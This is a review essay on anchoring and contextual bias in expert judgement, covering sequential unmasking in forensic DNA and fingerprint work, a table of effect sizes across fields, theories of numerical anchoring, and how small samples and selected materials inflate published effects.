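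*A General Model of Cognitive Bias in Human Judgment and Systematic Review* covers research in a neighbouring field, on psychologists and psychiatrists who assess people for courts. Of the 17 studies that tested for biases, 10 found significant effects and 7 did not. The proportion of positive findings may be inflated, because journals publish them more readily.

Newer work has not replaced the 2019 review. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) still relies on it and calls research on the subject "in its infancy".

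### Examining the trace before the suspect's sample

Krane and others proposed sequential unmasking for DNA in 2008, and Dror, Krane and colleagues developed it into linear sequential unmasking in 2015. The examiner works in a fixed order:

1. Examine the unclear trace from the crime scene without seeing the suspect's sample.
2. Record what the trace shows, including which features are reliable.
3. Look at the reference sample and compare the two.
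4. Log any later change to the first record, with the reason for it.

Krane called it "a controversial idea" that analysts should reach conclusions about the evidence before looking at references and write those conclusions down.

DNA analysis shows why the order could matter. The analyst reads a chart of peaks, each standing for a variant of a stretch of DNA. Suspect 3 in the Georgia case had variants 14 and 17 at one stretch. Suppose a chart has a clear peak at 14 and a faint one at 17 that could be noise. An analyst who already knows the suspect's variants may decide the faint peak is real because the suspect has a 17, then count it as evidence against the suspect. If the analyst had to classify the peak before opening the suspect's profile, the profile couldn't influence that decision. The log would show any later change, and a defence lawyer could ask about it.

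The procedure keeps the suspect's sample from setting the first interpretation, but the examiner's own reading sets it instead. Writing a reading down may make people slower to revise it, as may have happened with the veterinary radiologists who answered before they saw the AI's output. The procedure also has the examiner start with the poorest evidence, the situation that Heuer warned intelligence analysts about. Logging changes makes them visible but doesn't make an examiner more willing to correct a mistake.

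Little evidence shows that the full procedure improves accuracy. The Innocence Project noted in a 2017 poster that most research on bias in criminal justice demonstrated the problem and that few studies measured a remedy. Cooper and Meterko recommend four safeguards but describe them only as potentially valuable. These are controlling the order of information, limiting irrelevant information, giving examiners several reference samples instead of only the suspect's, and having someone who doesn't know the first result repeat the examination.

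The experiments on context don't fill the gap. The 17 DNA analysts were not told about the case, but they received the suspects' profiles together with the mixture, so they did not follow the sequence of interpreting the mixture first. Nobody knew whose DNA was in the mixture, so the researchers also couldn't say which conclusion was correct.

A direct test would use prints whose true source the researchers know. Half the examiners would see the latent print and the reference print together, and the others would see them in sequence. If 10% of answers were wrong in the first group and 5% in the second, and the readings were independent, about 435 readings per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An average-sized study of 37 examiners could collect that many if each examiner judged 24 pairs of prints. The researchers would need to count both missed and false matches,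 because a procedure that makes examiners more cautious could reduce false matches but increase missed ones.

### Which information belongs to the task

Hiding information can also remove something an examiner needs. Dror and Hampikian gave their analysts the DNA concentration and the equipment settings because those details affect how the peaks should be read. They withheld the plea deal because it has no bearing on the peaks. Context information is relevant to the task if it helps the examiner interpret the trace. Information that doesn't help with this can still be good evidence about the crime.

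Irrelevant information can make examiners more accurate. Kukucka describes an experiment by Stevenage and Bennett in which participants learned DNA results before they compared fingerprints. They did better when the DNA pointed to the right answer and worse when it pointed to the wrong one. The 2025 experiment on face recognition showed the same pattern. If the DNA results are usually right, examiners who follow them will make fewer mistakes overall.

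Kukucka answers that a court needs more than accuracy. Someone with no training in fingerprints could be right most of the time by repeating the DNA result, but that opinion would add nothing to the DNA evidence. Jurors who hear both are likely to treat them as independent and give the fingerprint opinion too much weight. The argument is convincing for fingerprint examiners, whose job is to supply separate evidence, and it holds even if they use the DNA result perfectly rationally.

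*Science, evidence, law, and justice* (2023) describes another reply, a statistical model by William Thompson. In this model, irrelevant information leads examiners to declare a match on weaker evidence, which can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. An innocent suspect who confessed under pressure would be especially at risk, because the false confession would make a false match more likely.

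Critics and defenders also disagree about how to define task-relevant information. In a commentary on another review by Curley and colleagues, Thompson (2020) argued that they had no clear definition of task relevance, and that this undermined their claim that using irrelevant information is not necessarily an error. Curley, Munro and Lages replied that relevant information is hard to distinguish from irrelevant information when a forensic decision has several phases, and that they do not endorse using irrelevant information.

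This problem is hardest for pathologists, because a fall and a push can leave the same fracture, and they often can't tell from the body alone whether a death was an accident. Kukucka recalls death investigators insisting that they need unlimited access to information. Dror agrees that they need context, but he, Wolf and others warn in *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* (2022) that some of that information is much less objective than the rest.

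An expanded version of linear sequential unmasking tries to deal with this by ranking the information instead of hiding it. Examiners consider how relevant and objective each item is and how strongly it could bias them, then decide what to see first. They should also report what they were told, including the police's theory.

Dror uses the example of George Floyd, whom a Minneapolis police officer killed in 2020. The medical examiner chose not to watch the videos before the autopsy, to avoid bias. Dror argues that examiners should also consider whether a video might guide the autopsy more than it biases it. If a video shows where someone pressed on a body, the pathologist can look for injuries there, some of which may be impossible to examine later.

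## How large the effects are and why they differ

Researchers testing for anchoring in geology, medicine, forensic science and intelligence analysis reported their results in different units. The table below gives the main results in the original units and, where possible, as standardised differences. In the fourth column, "no" means that participants formed their first interpretation themselves, although the researchers often controlled what participants saw beforehand.

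| Field and researchers | Participants | What differed | First interpretation randomised? | Difference | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, Rohrlich and colleagues | 40 students | Blurrier or clearer first view | No | Varied with blur | 1.07 |
| Geology, Alcalde and colleagues | 91 students | Faults drawn sloping left or right | No | 53 points | Not converted |
| Geology, Macrae and colleagues | 49 geoscientists | Told to explain the history or not | No | 1.6 features | 0.87 |
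| Medicine, LeBlanc | 40 students | False or correct diagnosis suggested | Assigned by the researchers | 45 points | 1.08 |
| Medicine, LeBlanc | 28 residents | False or correct diagnosis suggested | Assigned by the researchers | 49 points | 1.18 |
| Medicine, *Misleading one detail* | 51 senior doctors | Misleading detail present or absent | No | 60 points | 1.68 |
| Medicine, Al Essa and colleagues | 58 students | Misleading detail early or absent | No | 20 points | 0.66 |
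| Medicine, Al Essa and colleagues | 58 students | Misleading detail early or late | No | 3 points | 0.08 |
| Medicine, Bergus and colleagues | 315 family doctors | Same evidence in two orders | No | 8 points | 0.25 |
| Medicine, Ly and colleagues | 108,019 visits | Triage note names heart failure or not | No | 4.6 points | 0.26 |
| Radiology, Branch and colleagues | 15 radiologists | Random number from a "colleague" or none | Yes, as a number | Score of 71% or 48% | Not converted |
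| Radiology, Fogliato and colleagues | 19 veterinary radiologists | AI's result before or after own reading | No | 6 points | 0.15 |
| Forensic science, Nakhaeizadeh and colleagues | 27 students and professionals | Told "male" or told nothing | Semi-randomly | 41 points | 0.95 |
| Forensic science, Nakhaeizadeh and colleagues | 28 students and professionals | Told "male" or told "female" | Semi-randomly | 72 points | Not converted |
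| Forensic science, Dror, Melinek and colleagues | 133 pathologists | Child and caretaker described differently | No | 22 points | 0.70 |
| Forensic science, Dror, Charlton and Péron | 5 fingerprint experts | Told that the match was an error | No | 4 of 5 changed | Not converted |
| Intelligence analysis, Cheikes and colleagues | 24 analysts and others | Matrix used or not | No | 11 points, not significant | Not converted |

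Bergus and colleagues found a shift towards the latest evidence, and Macrae and colleagues tested a remedy, so their two figures are not estimates of anchoring on a first interpretation.

### Turning percentages into a standardised difference

LeBlanc's students saw the same photographs with the same histories. They chose the correct disease 69% of the time after a correct suggestion and 24% of the time after a false one. The conversion takes four steps:

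1. Turn each percentage into odds: 0.69 ÷ 0.31 = 2.23, and 0.24 ÷ 0.76 = 0.316.
2. Divide one by the other to get the odds ratio: 2.23 ÷ 0.316 = 7.05.
3. Take the natural logarithm: ln 7.05 = 1.95.
4. Multiply by √3 ÷ π, which is about 0.551: 1.95 × 0.551 = 1.08.

The method assumes that each choice reflects a continuous degree of preference, and that these preferences follow a logistic curve, which looks much like a bell curve. The last step divides by that curve's standard deviation. The results are rough because most participants judged several cases, so the spread mixes differences between people with differences between cases.

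Five rows have no standardised difference. The 53 points in Alcalde and colleagues' experiment could easily be converted to one, but the students sorted themselves into the two groups, so the result would not measure anchoring. Branch and colleagues gave a single score for how well a whole group separated cancers from healthy breasts and did not report the spread between radiologists.

In the skeleton experiment, nobody who heard "female" answered "male", so the odds of that answer were zero and the odds ratio is infinite. Researchers sometimes avoid this by adding a small amount to every count. Here, adding 0.5 gives a standardised difference of 2.3 and adding 0.1 gives 3.2, so the estimate would depend heavily on an arbitrary choice.

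The fingerprint experiment had no comparison group. Cheikes and colleagues gave everyone the evidence in the same order, so their data cannot isolate the effect of what came first. The 412 geoscientists who interpreted the synthetic seismic image are not in the table because each made only one interpretation.

### How numerical anchoring compares

Numerical anchoring is one of the more secure findings in psychology. In the first Many Labs project, reported in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated experiments on 13 effects with 36 samples totalling 6,344 people. Anchoring was among the ten effects that replicated consistently. *Ok Google*, a later study that reused the materials, describes one of the tasks. People saw either 100 or 50,000 as a possible number of babies born each day in the United States, then gave their own estimates, which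 moved towards the number they had seen.

Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combined 1,280 comparisons between people who saw a high number and people who saw a low one. The average standardised difference was 0.825, with a plausible range of 0.765 to 0.884. It remained large after they corrected for publication bias, journals' tendency to publish clear effects more readily than weak ones, and their preprint, *50 Years of Anchoring*, describes the reduction as small.

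About 94% of the variation between the results came from real differences between the experiments, not chance, so the average is a poor guide to any single experiment. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024) found an average effect of 0.70 across 41 studies, with a standard deviation of 0.52. If the effects follow a bell curve, about a third lie below 0.18 or above 1.22.

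Schley and Weingarten found that the anchoring effect is weaker, or disappears, when the anchor is a random number, when it measures something other than what people are estimating, or when people just happen to see it. This suggests that part of the average effect comes from people sensibly treating the anchor as a hint.

Legal decisions are closer to expert judgement. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined 29 studies in which 8,549 people decided on damages or prison terms. The standardised difference was 0.91 between people who saw a high number and those who saw a low one, but 0.58 between people who saw a number and those who saw none.

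Comparing a false diagnosis with a correct one is like comparing a high number with a low one, because the two groups' judgments move in opposite directions. LeBlanc's figures of 1.08 and 1.18 should therefore be compared with 0.825 or 0.91, not 0.58. The choice of comparison also mattered in the skeleton experiment, where hearing "male" made a difference of 41 points compared with hearing nothing and 72 points compared with hearing "female".

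Suggested interpretations thus seem to have at least as much influence as numbers. But a typical experiment with numbers ends when the participant gives an estimate, before any further evidence could lead them to revise it. Even a large numerical effect is therefore little evidence about whether experts revise an interpretation too slowly. The experiments that changed only the order of the evidence test this more directly, and their effects are much smaller.

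### Two theories of numerical anchoring

In a more detailed version of Tversky and Kahneman's idea of insufficient adjustment, people move away from the anchor in steps and stop at the first value that seems plausible. For example, someone estimating the boiling point of water on Mount Everest might start from 100°C and work down. If they consider anything from 65°C to 85°C plausible, they will stop at 85°C, the end of the range nearest the anchor.

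According to the theory of selective accessibility, an anchor brings to mind knowledge that fits it. Bystranowski and colleagues explain that people first suppose the true value equals the anchor and look for knowledge that supports this. Someone who considers whether the tallest redwood is 168 metres high may think of pictures of enormous trunks. Even after rejecting 168 metres, they still have those pictures in mind and give a high estimate.

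Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested a prediction of the first theory. If people move away from the anchor step by step, those with less time should stop closer to it. In four preregistered experiments with 898 people, the researchers found almost no effect of time pressure on anchoring. The average correlation was 0.02, with a plausible range of −0.045 to 0.086.

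The most convincing of these experiments had 368 participants, some of whom had only seven seconds for each answer. Those with the time limit took 4.2 seconds on average and the others took 9.9, and the anchors had a large effect on both groups. But the researchers left out 52 people who ran out of time, who may have included some of those most affected by the pressure. In another experiment, people with a time limit did not report feeling more hurried. The results are evidence against the idea that people move steadily in one direction, and Röseler and colleagues suggest that they may instead move back and forth.

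Selective accessibility has problems too. Röseler and colleagues consider it falsified because other researchers failed to replicate one of its key results. Bystranowski and colleagues make the weaker claim that the available evidence does not favour it over its main modern rival, in which the anchor changes only how people use the response scale. They also point out that the mechanism behind it, testing a hypothesis by looking for support, is well established elsewhere in psychology.

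The idea behind selective accessibility could still apply to interpretations, and it fits them better than it fits numbers, because "normal fault" or "Cushing's disease" brings far more knowledge to mind than "168 metres", including a list of features to look for. The theory predicts that a suggestion will change which features people report, as LeBlanc found. Nobody has tested this in geology by suggesting an interpretation and recording which features people notice.

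Insufficient adjustment is harder to apply, because an expert can't move from an interpretation of stretching to one of compression in small steps. It could apply to the probability an expert states, which can change gradually. Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model treats belief this way, but its step-by-step form predicts that the latest evidence will count for more than earlier evidence.

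One experiment has tested the theory with anchors that were not numbers. Röseler and colleagues report that Yik and others asked people to infer the feelings of characters in stories and found stronger anchoring under time pressure. The difference was significant only with high anchors, and the study was not preregistered.

Interpreting data also usually means choosing between options, and anchoring may be weaker when people choose. In one of the four experiments, 60 people picked one of two numbers to estimate how many letters of one kind a display contained. The anchors had no significant effect, but the researchers had planned for 100 people, so they may have missed a modest effect.

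### False information and early information

In the table, misleading information changed answers by 20 to 60 percentage points, while moving the same information earlier or later changed them by 3 to 8. Al Essa and colleagues found both patterns in the same students, whose answers depended more on what they learned than on when they learned it.

A false suggestion will mislead even a reader who weighs all the evidence correctly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a photograph favours the correct disease by 3 to 1 and that experience justifies trusting a colleague's suggestion by 4 to 1. A correct suggestion raises the odds of the correct disease to 12 to 1, or 92%, and a false one lowers them to 3 to 4, or 43%. The gap is 49 points, although neither reader anchored. LeBlanc counted choices rather than probabilities, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a difference as large as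 LeBlanc's doesn't prove an error in reasoning.

### Weak data and strong data

The same influence changes percentages more when the data are ambiguous. If a suggestion triples the odds of a diagnosis, a reader who thought it 50% likely moves to 75%, while a reader who thought it 95% likely moves only to 98%. Researchers who choose unclear images will therefore find larger differences than those who choose clear ones, even if readers give the suggestion the same weight in both cases.

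This also explains why the ranking of the rows depends on the unit. The triage label lowered testing by 4.6 points and the order of the evidence moved family doctors' estimates by 8.2 points, but the standardised differences are about the same. Few patients in the triage study were tested even without the label, so a small change in points was a large proportional change.

Information that is too weak will have no visible effect, which may be why the Norwegian experiment on medical students found none.

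### One case and many cases

The experiments on the skeleton, the child's death and the Georgia DNA sample each used a single case. Adding participants would make the result for that case more precise but would not show whether it holds for other cases. In Alcalde and colleagues' test of question marks in figures, for example, the choice of image affected ratings far more than the question marks did.

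Monin and Oppenheimer, in a comment on the Many Labs project, recommend that researchers use several versions of their material, partly because this gives more realistic estimates of effect size. Forensic researchers could do this by varying the caretaker across 20 child deaths with different injuries. They could then report how much the caretaker's effect varies between deaths, and whether it is smaller when the injuries are less ambiguous.

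### Scoring against experts

Many studies measure accuracy by comparing participants' answers with those of other experts, because nobody knows the true answer. Random mistakes by those other experts make effects look smaller. Suppose one group is right 90% of the time and another 70%, and the experts who set the standard are wrong in a random tenth of yes-or-no cases. The groups will then seem to be right 82% and 66% of the time, so the measured gap will be 16 points instead of 20.

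Shared mistakes are more serious, because if the experts formed the same wrong first impression as the participants, participants who stuck to it will look accurate. Scores can also depend on something other than accuracy. For example, Macrae and colleagues' scoring may have favored people who wrote more. Bond and colleagues avoided both problems by building an image with a known history.

### Experts and novices

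Few of the studies found that experience reliably protects against anchoring. The table compares less and more experienced people within the same study, except in the legal rows, which combine results from different studies.

| What the researchers measured | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or unclear interpretations of a seismic image | 76% (students) | 76% (over 15 years) |
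| Loss of correct answers after a false diagnosis instead of a correct one | 45 points (students) | 49 points (residents) |
| Shift in ratings of neutral findings, as a share of the scale | 9% (up to 10 years) | 5% (over 10 years) |
| Following altered AI advice seen before reading a mammogram | 42% (least experienced) | 30% (most experienced) |
| Legal decisions, a number against none | 0.64 (lay people) | 0.49 (legal professionals) |
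| Legal decisions, a high number against a low one | 0.94 (lay people) | 0.84 (legal professionals) |

The neutral findings and legal decisions suggest that experts may be somewhat less susceptible, but neither legal difference is statistically significant. The legal comparison counts law students as professionals, which could hide an effect of experience. The mammogram figures come from only two readers at each level.

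Orr and Guthrie reported a similar pattern in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation* (2006). According to Bystranowski and colleagues, anchoring affected professional negotiators less on average, but the difference was again not significant.

An experiment would need about 2,800 professionals and 2,800 lay people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference in anchoring of 0.15 standard deviations. Most studies of experts have fewer than 100 participants, so their failure to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. Standardised differences can also make experts look more susceptible than they are if experts' scores vary less than lay people's.

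Knowing the subject may help more than years of practice. Schley and Weingarten's preprint reports that anchors had less effect on people with relevant knowledge, both in the earlier studies and in a new preregistered one with 1,968 participants. In geology, an advanced degree predicted correct interpretations of the synthetic image, but length of experience did not. *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully*, by Mayer and Rebholz, also concludes that expertise reduces anchoring, though it notes that earlier studies found weaker, similar and even stronger anchoring in experts.

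Knowledgeable people are also susceptible to anchoring. The book chapter *Anchoring effect* describes an experiment in which trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience were swayed by the sentence the prosecutor demanded. A demand may carry some information about the seriousness of the crime, but Wilson and colleagues describe judges who were also swayed by dice rolls, which carry none.

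Employers probably can't solve the problem by selecting people who resist anchors. Röseler and colleagues tested whether people strongly influenced by an anchor on one question were also strongly influenced on others, and found an average correlation of only about 0.13. However, they had no data from experts, and their tasks concerned numbers.

### How small samples and selected images inflate estimates

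Suppose the true standardised difference is 0.3 and researchers compare two groups of 20 people. The result will be statistically significant only if the measured difference is at least 0.64, which will happen about one time in seven. If journals publish only significant results, every published study of this size will report an effect more than twice as large as the true one. The exaggeration is smaller in larger studies, because smaller differences can reach significance.

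The legal studies are consistent with this. Bystranowski and colleagues list 37 comparisons between high and low anchors. The standardised difference averages 1.63 in the five smallest, which had 11 to 19 people each, and 0.46 in the five largest, which had 118 to 173. But the studies also differed in their cases and anchors, and the link between sample size and effect size across all 37 comparisons was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

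Bystranowski and colleagues corrected for missing studies using trim-and-fill. The results of small studies vary more by chance, but they should scatter evenly around the average. If small studies that found weak effects are missing, the method adds mirror images of those that found strong effects and recalculates the average. This reduced the estimated effect of seeing a high number rather than a low one from 0.91 to 0.62, and of seeing a number rather than none from 0.58 to 0.40. They warn that such corrections work poorly when true effects vary as much as they do here.

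Other collections show less bias. In *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2022) compiled 96 studies with 21,359 participants and found no difference between published and unpublished studies, or between preregistered studies and others. But they could include only studies whose data they could get, and researchers who share their data may be less likely to report exaggerated effects.

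Some effects have shrunk as evidence accumulated. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, reviewed 53 studies of whether arbitrary numbers change the prices people will pay or accept. Early experiments found strong and consistent effects, but later experiments found weaker and less consistent effects. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* estimates that numbers people merely happen to see have an effect near zero, after correcting for the larger effects in smaller studies.

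Research on experts is probably more vulnerable to inflated effects than research on numerical anchoring, because specialists are hard to recruit and most studies of them are small. Forensic science also has no collection comparable to the 96 studies with open data. The correction for legal decisions removed about a third of the effect, and a similar correction might therefore be too small for forensic science.

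Choosing material for its strong effects also inflates estimates. In one of their four experiments, Röseler and colleagues first tested 30 questions about the lengths of rivers on 31 people and kept the six on which anchors had the most influence. Those six had an average effect of 1.79 in the pretest, but the researchers expected it to fall because some questions had probably shown large effects by chance. The average was 1.18 with 180 new people. The two figures were calculated slightly differently, which may explain part of the drop.

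In experiments on experts, researchers often select their material too, as Fogliato and colleagues did with disputed X-rays and LeBlanc did with plausible false diagnoses. These choices make an effect easier to detect, which is useful in a small experiment, but they also make it larger than it would be in a typical case. To estimate the everyday effect, researchers would need to draw cases at random from a hospital's or laboratory's files, without excluding the clear ones.
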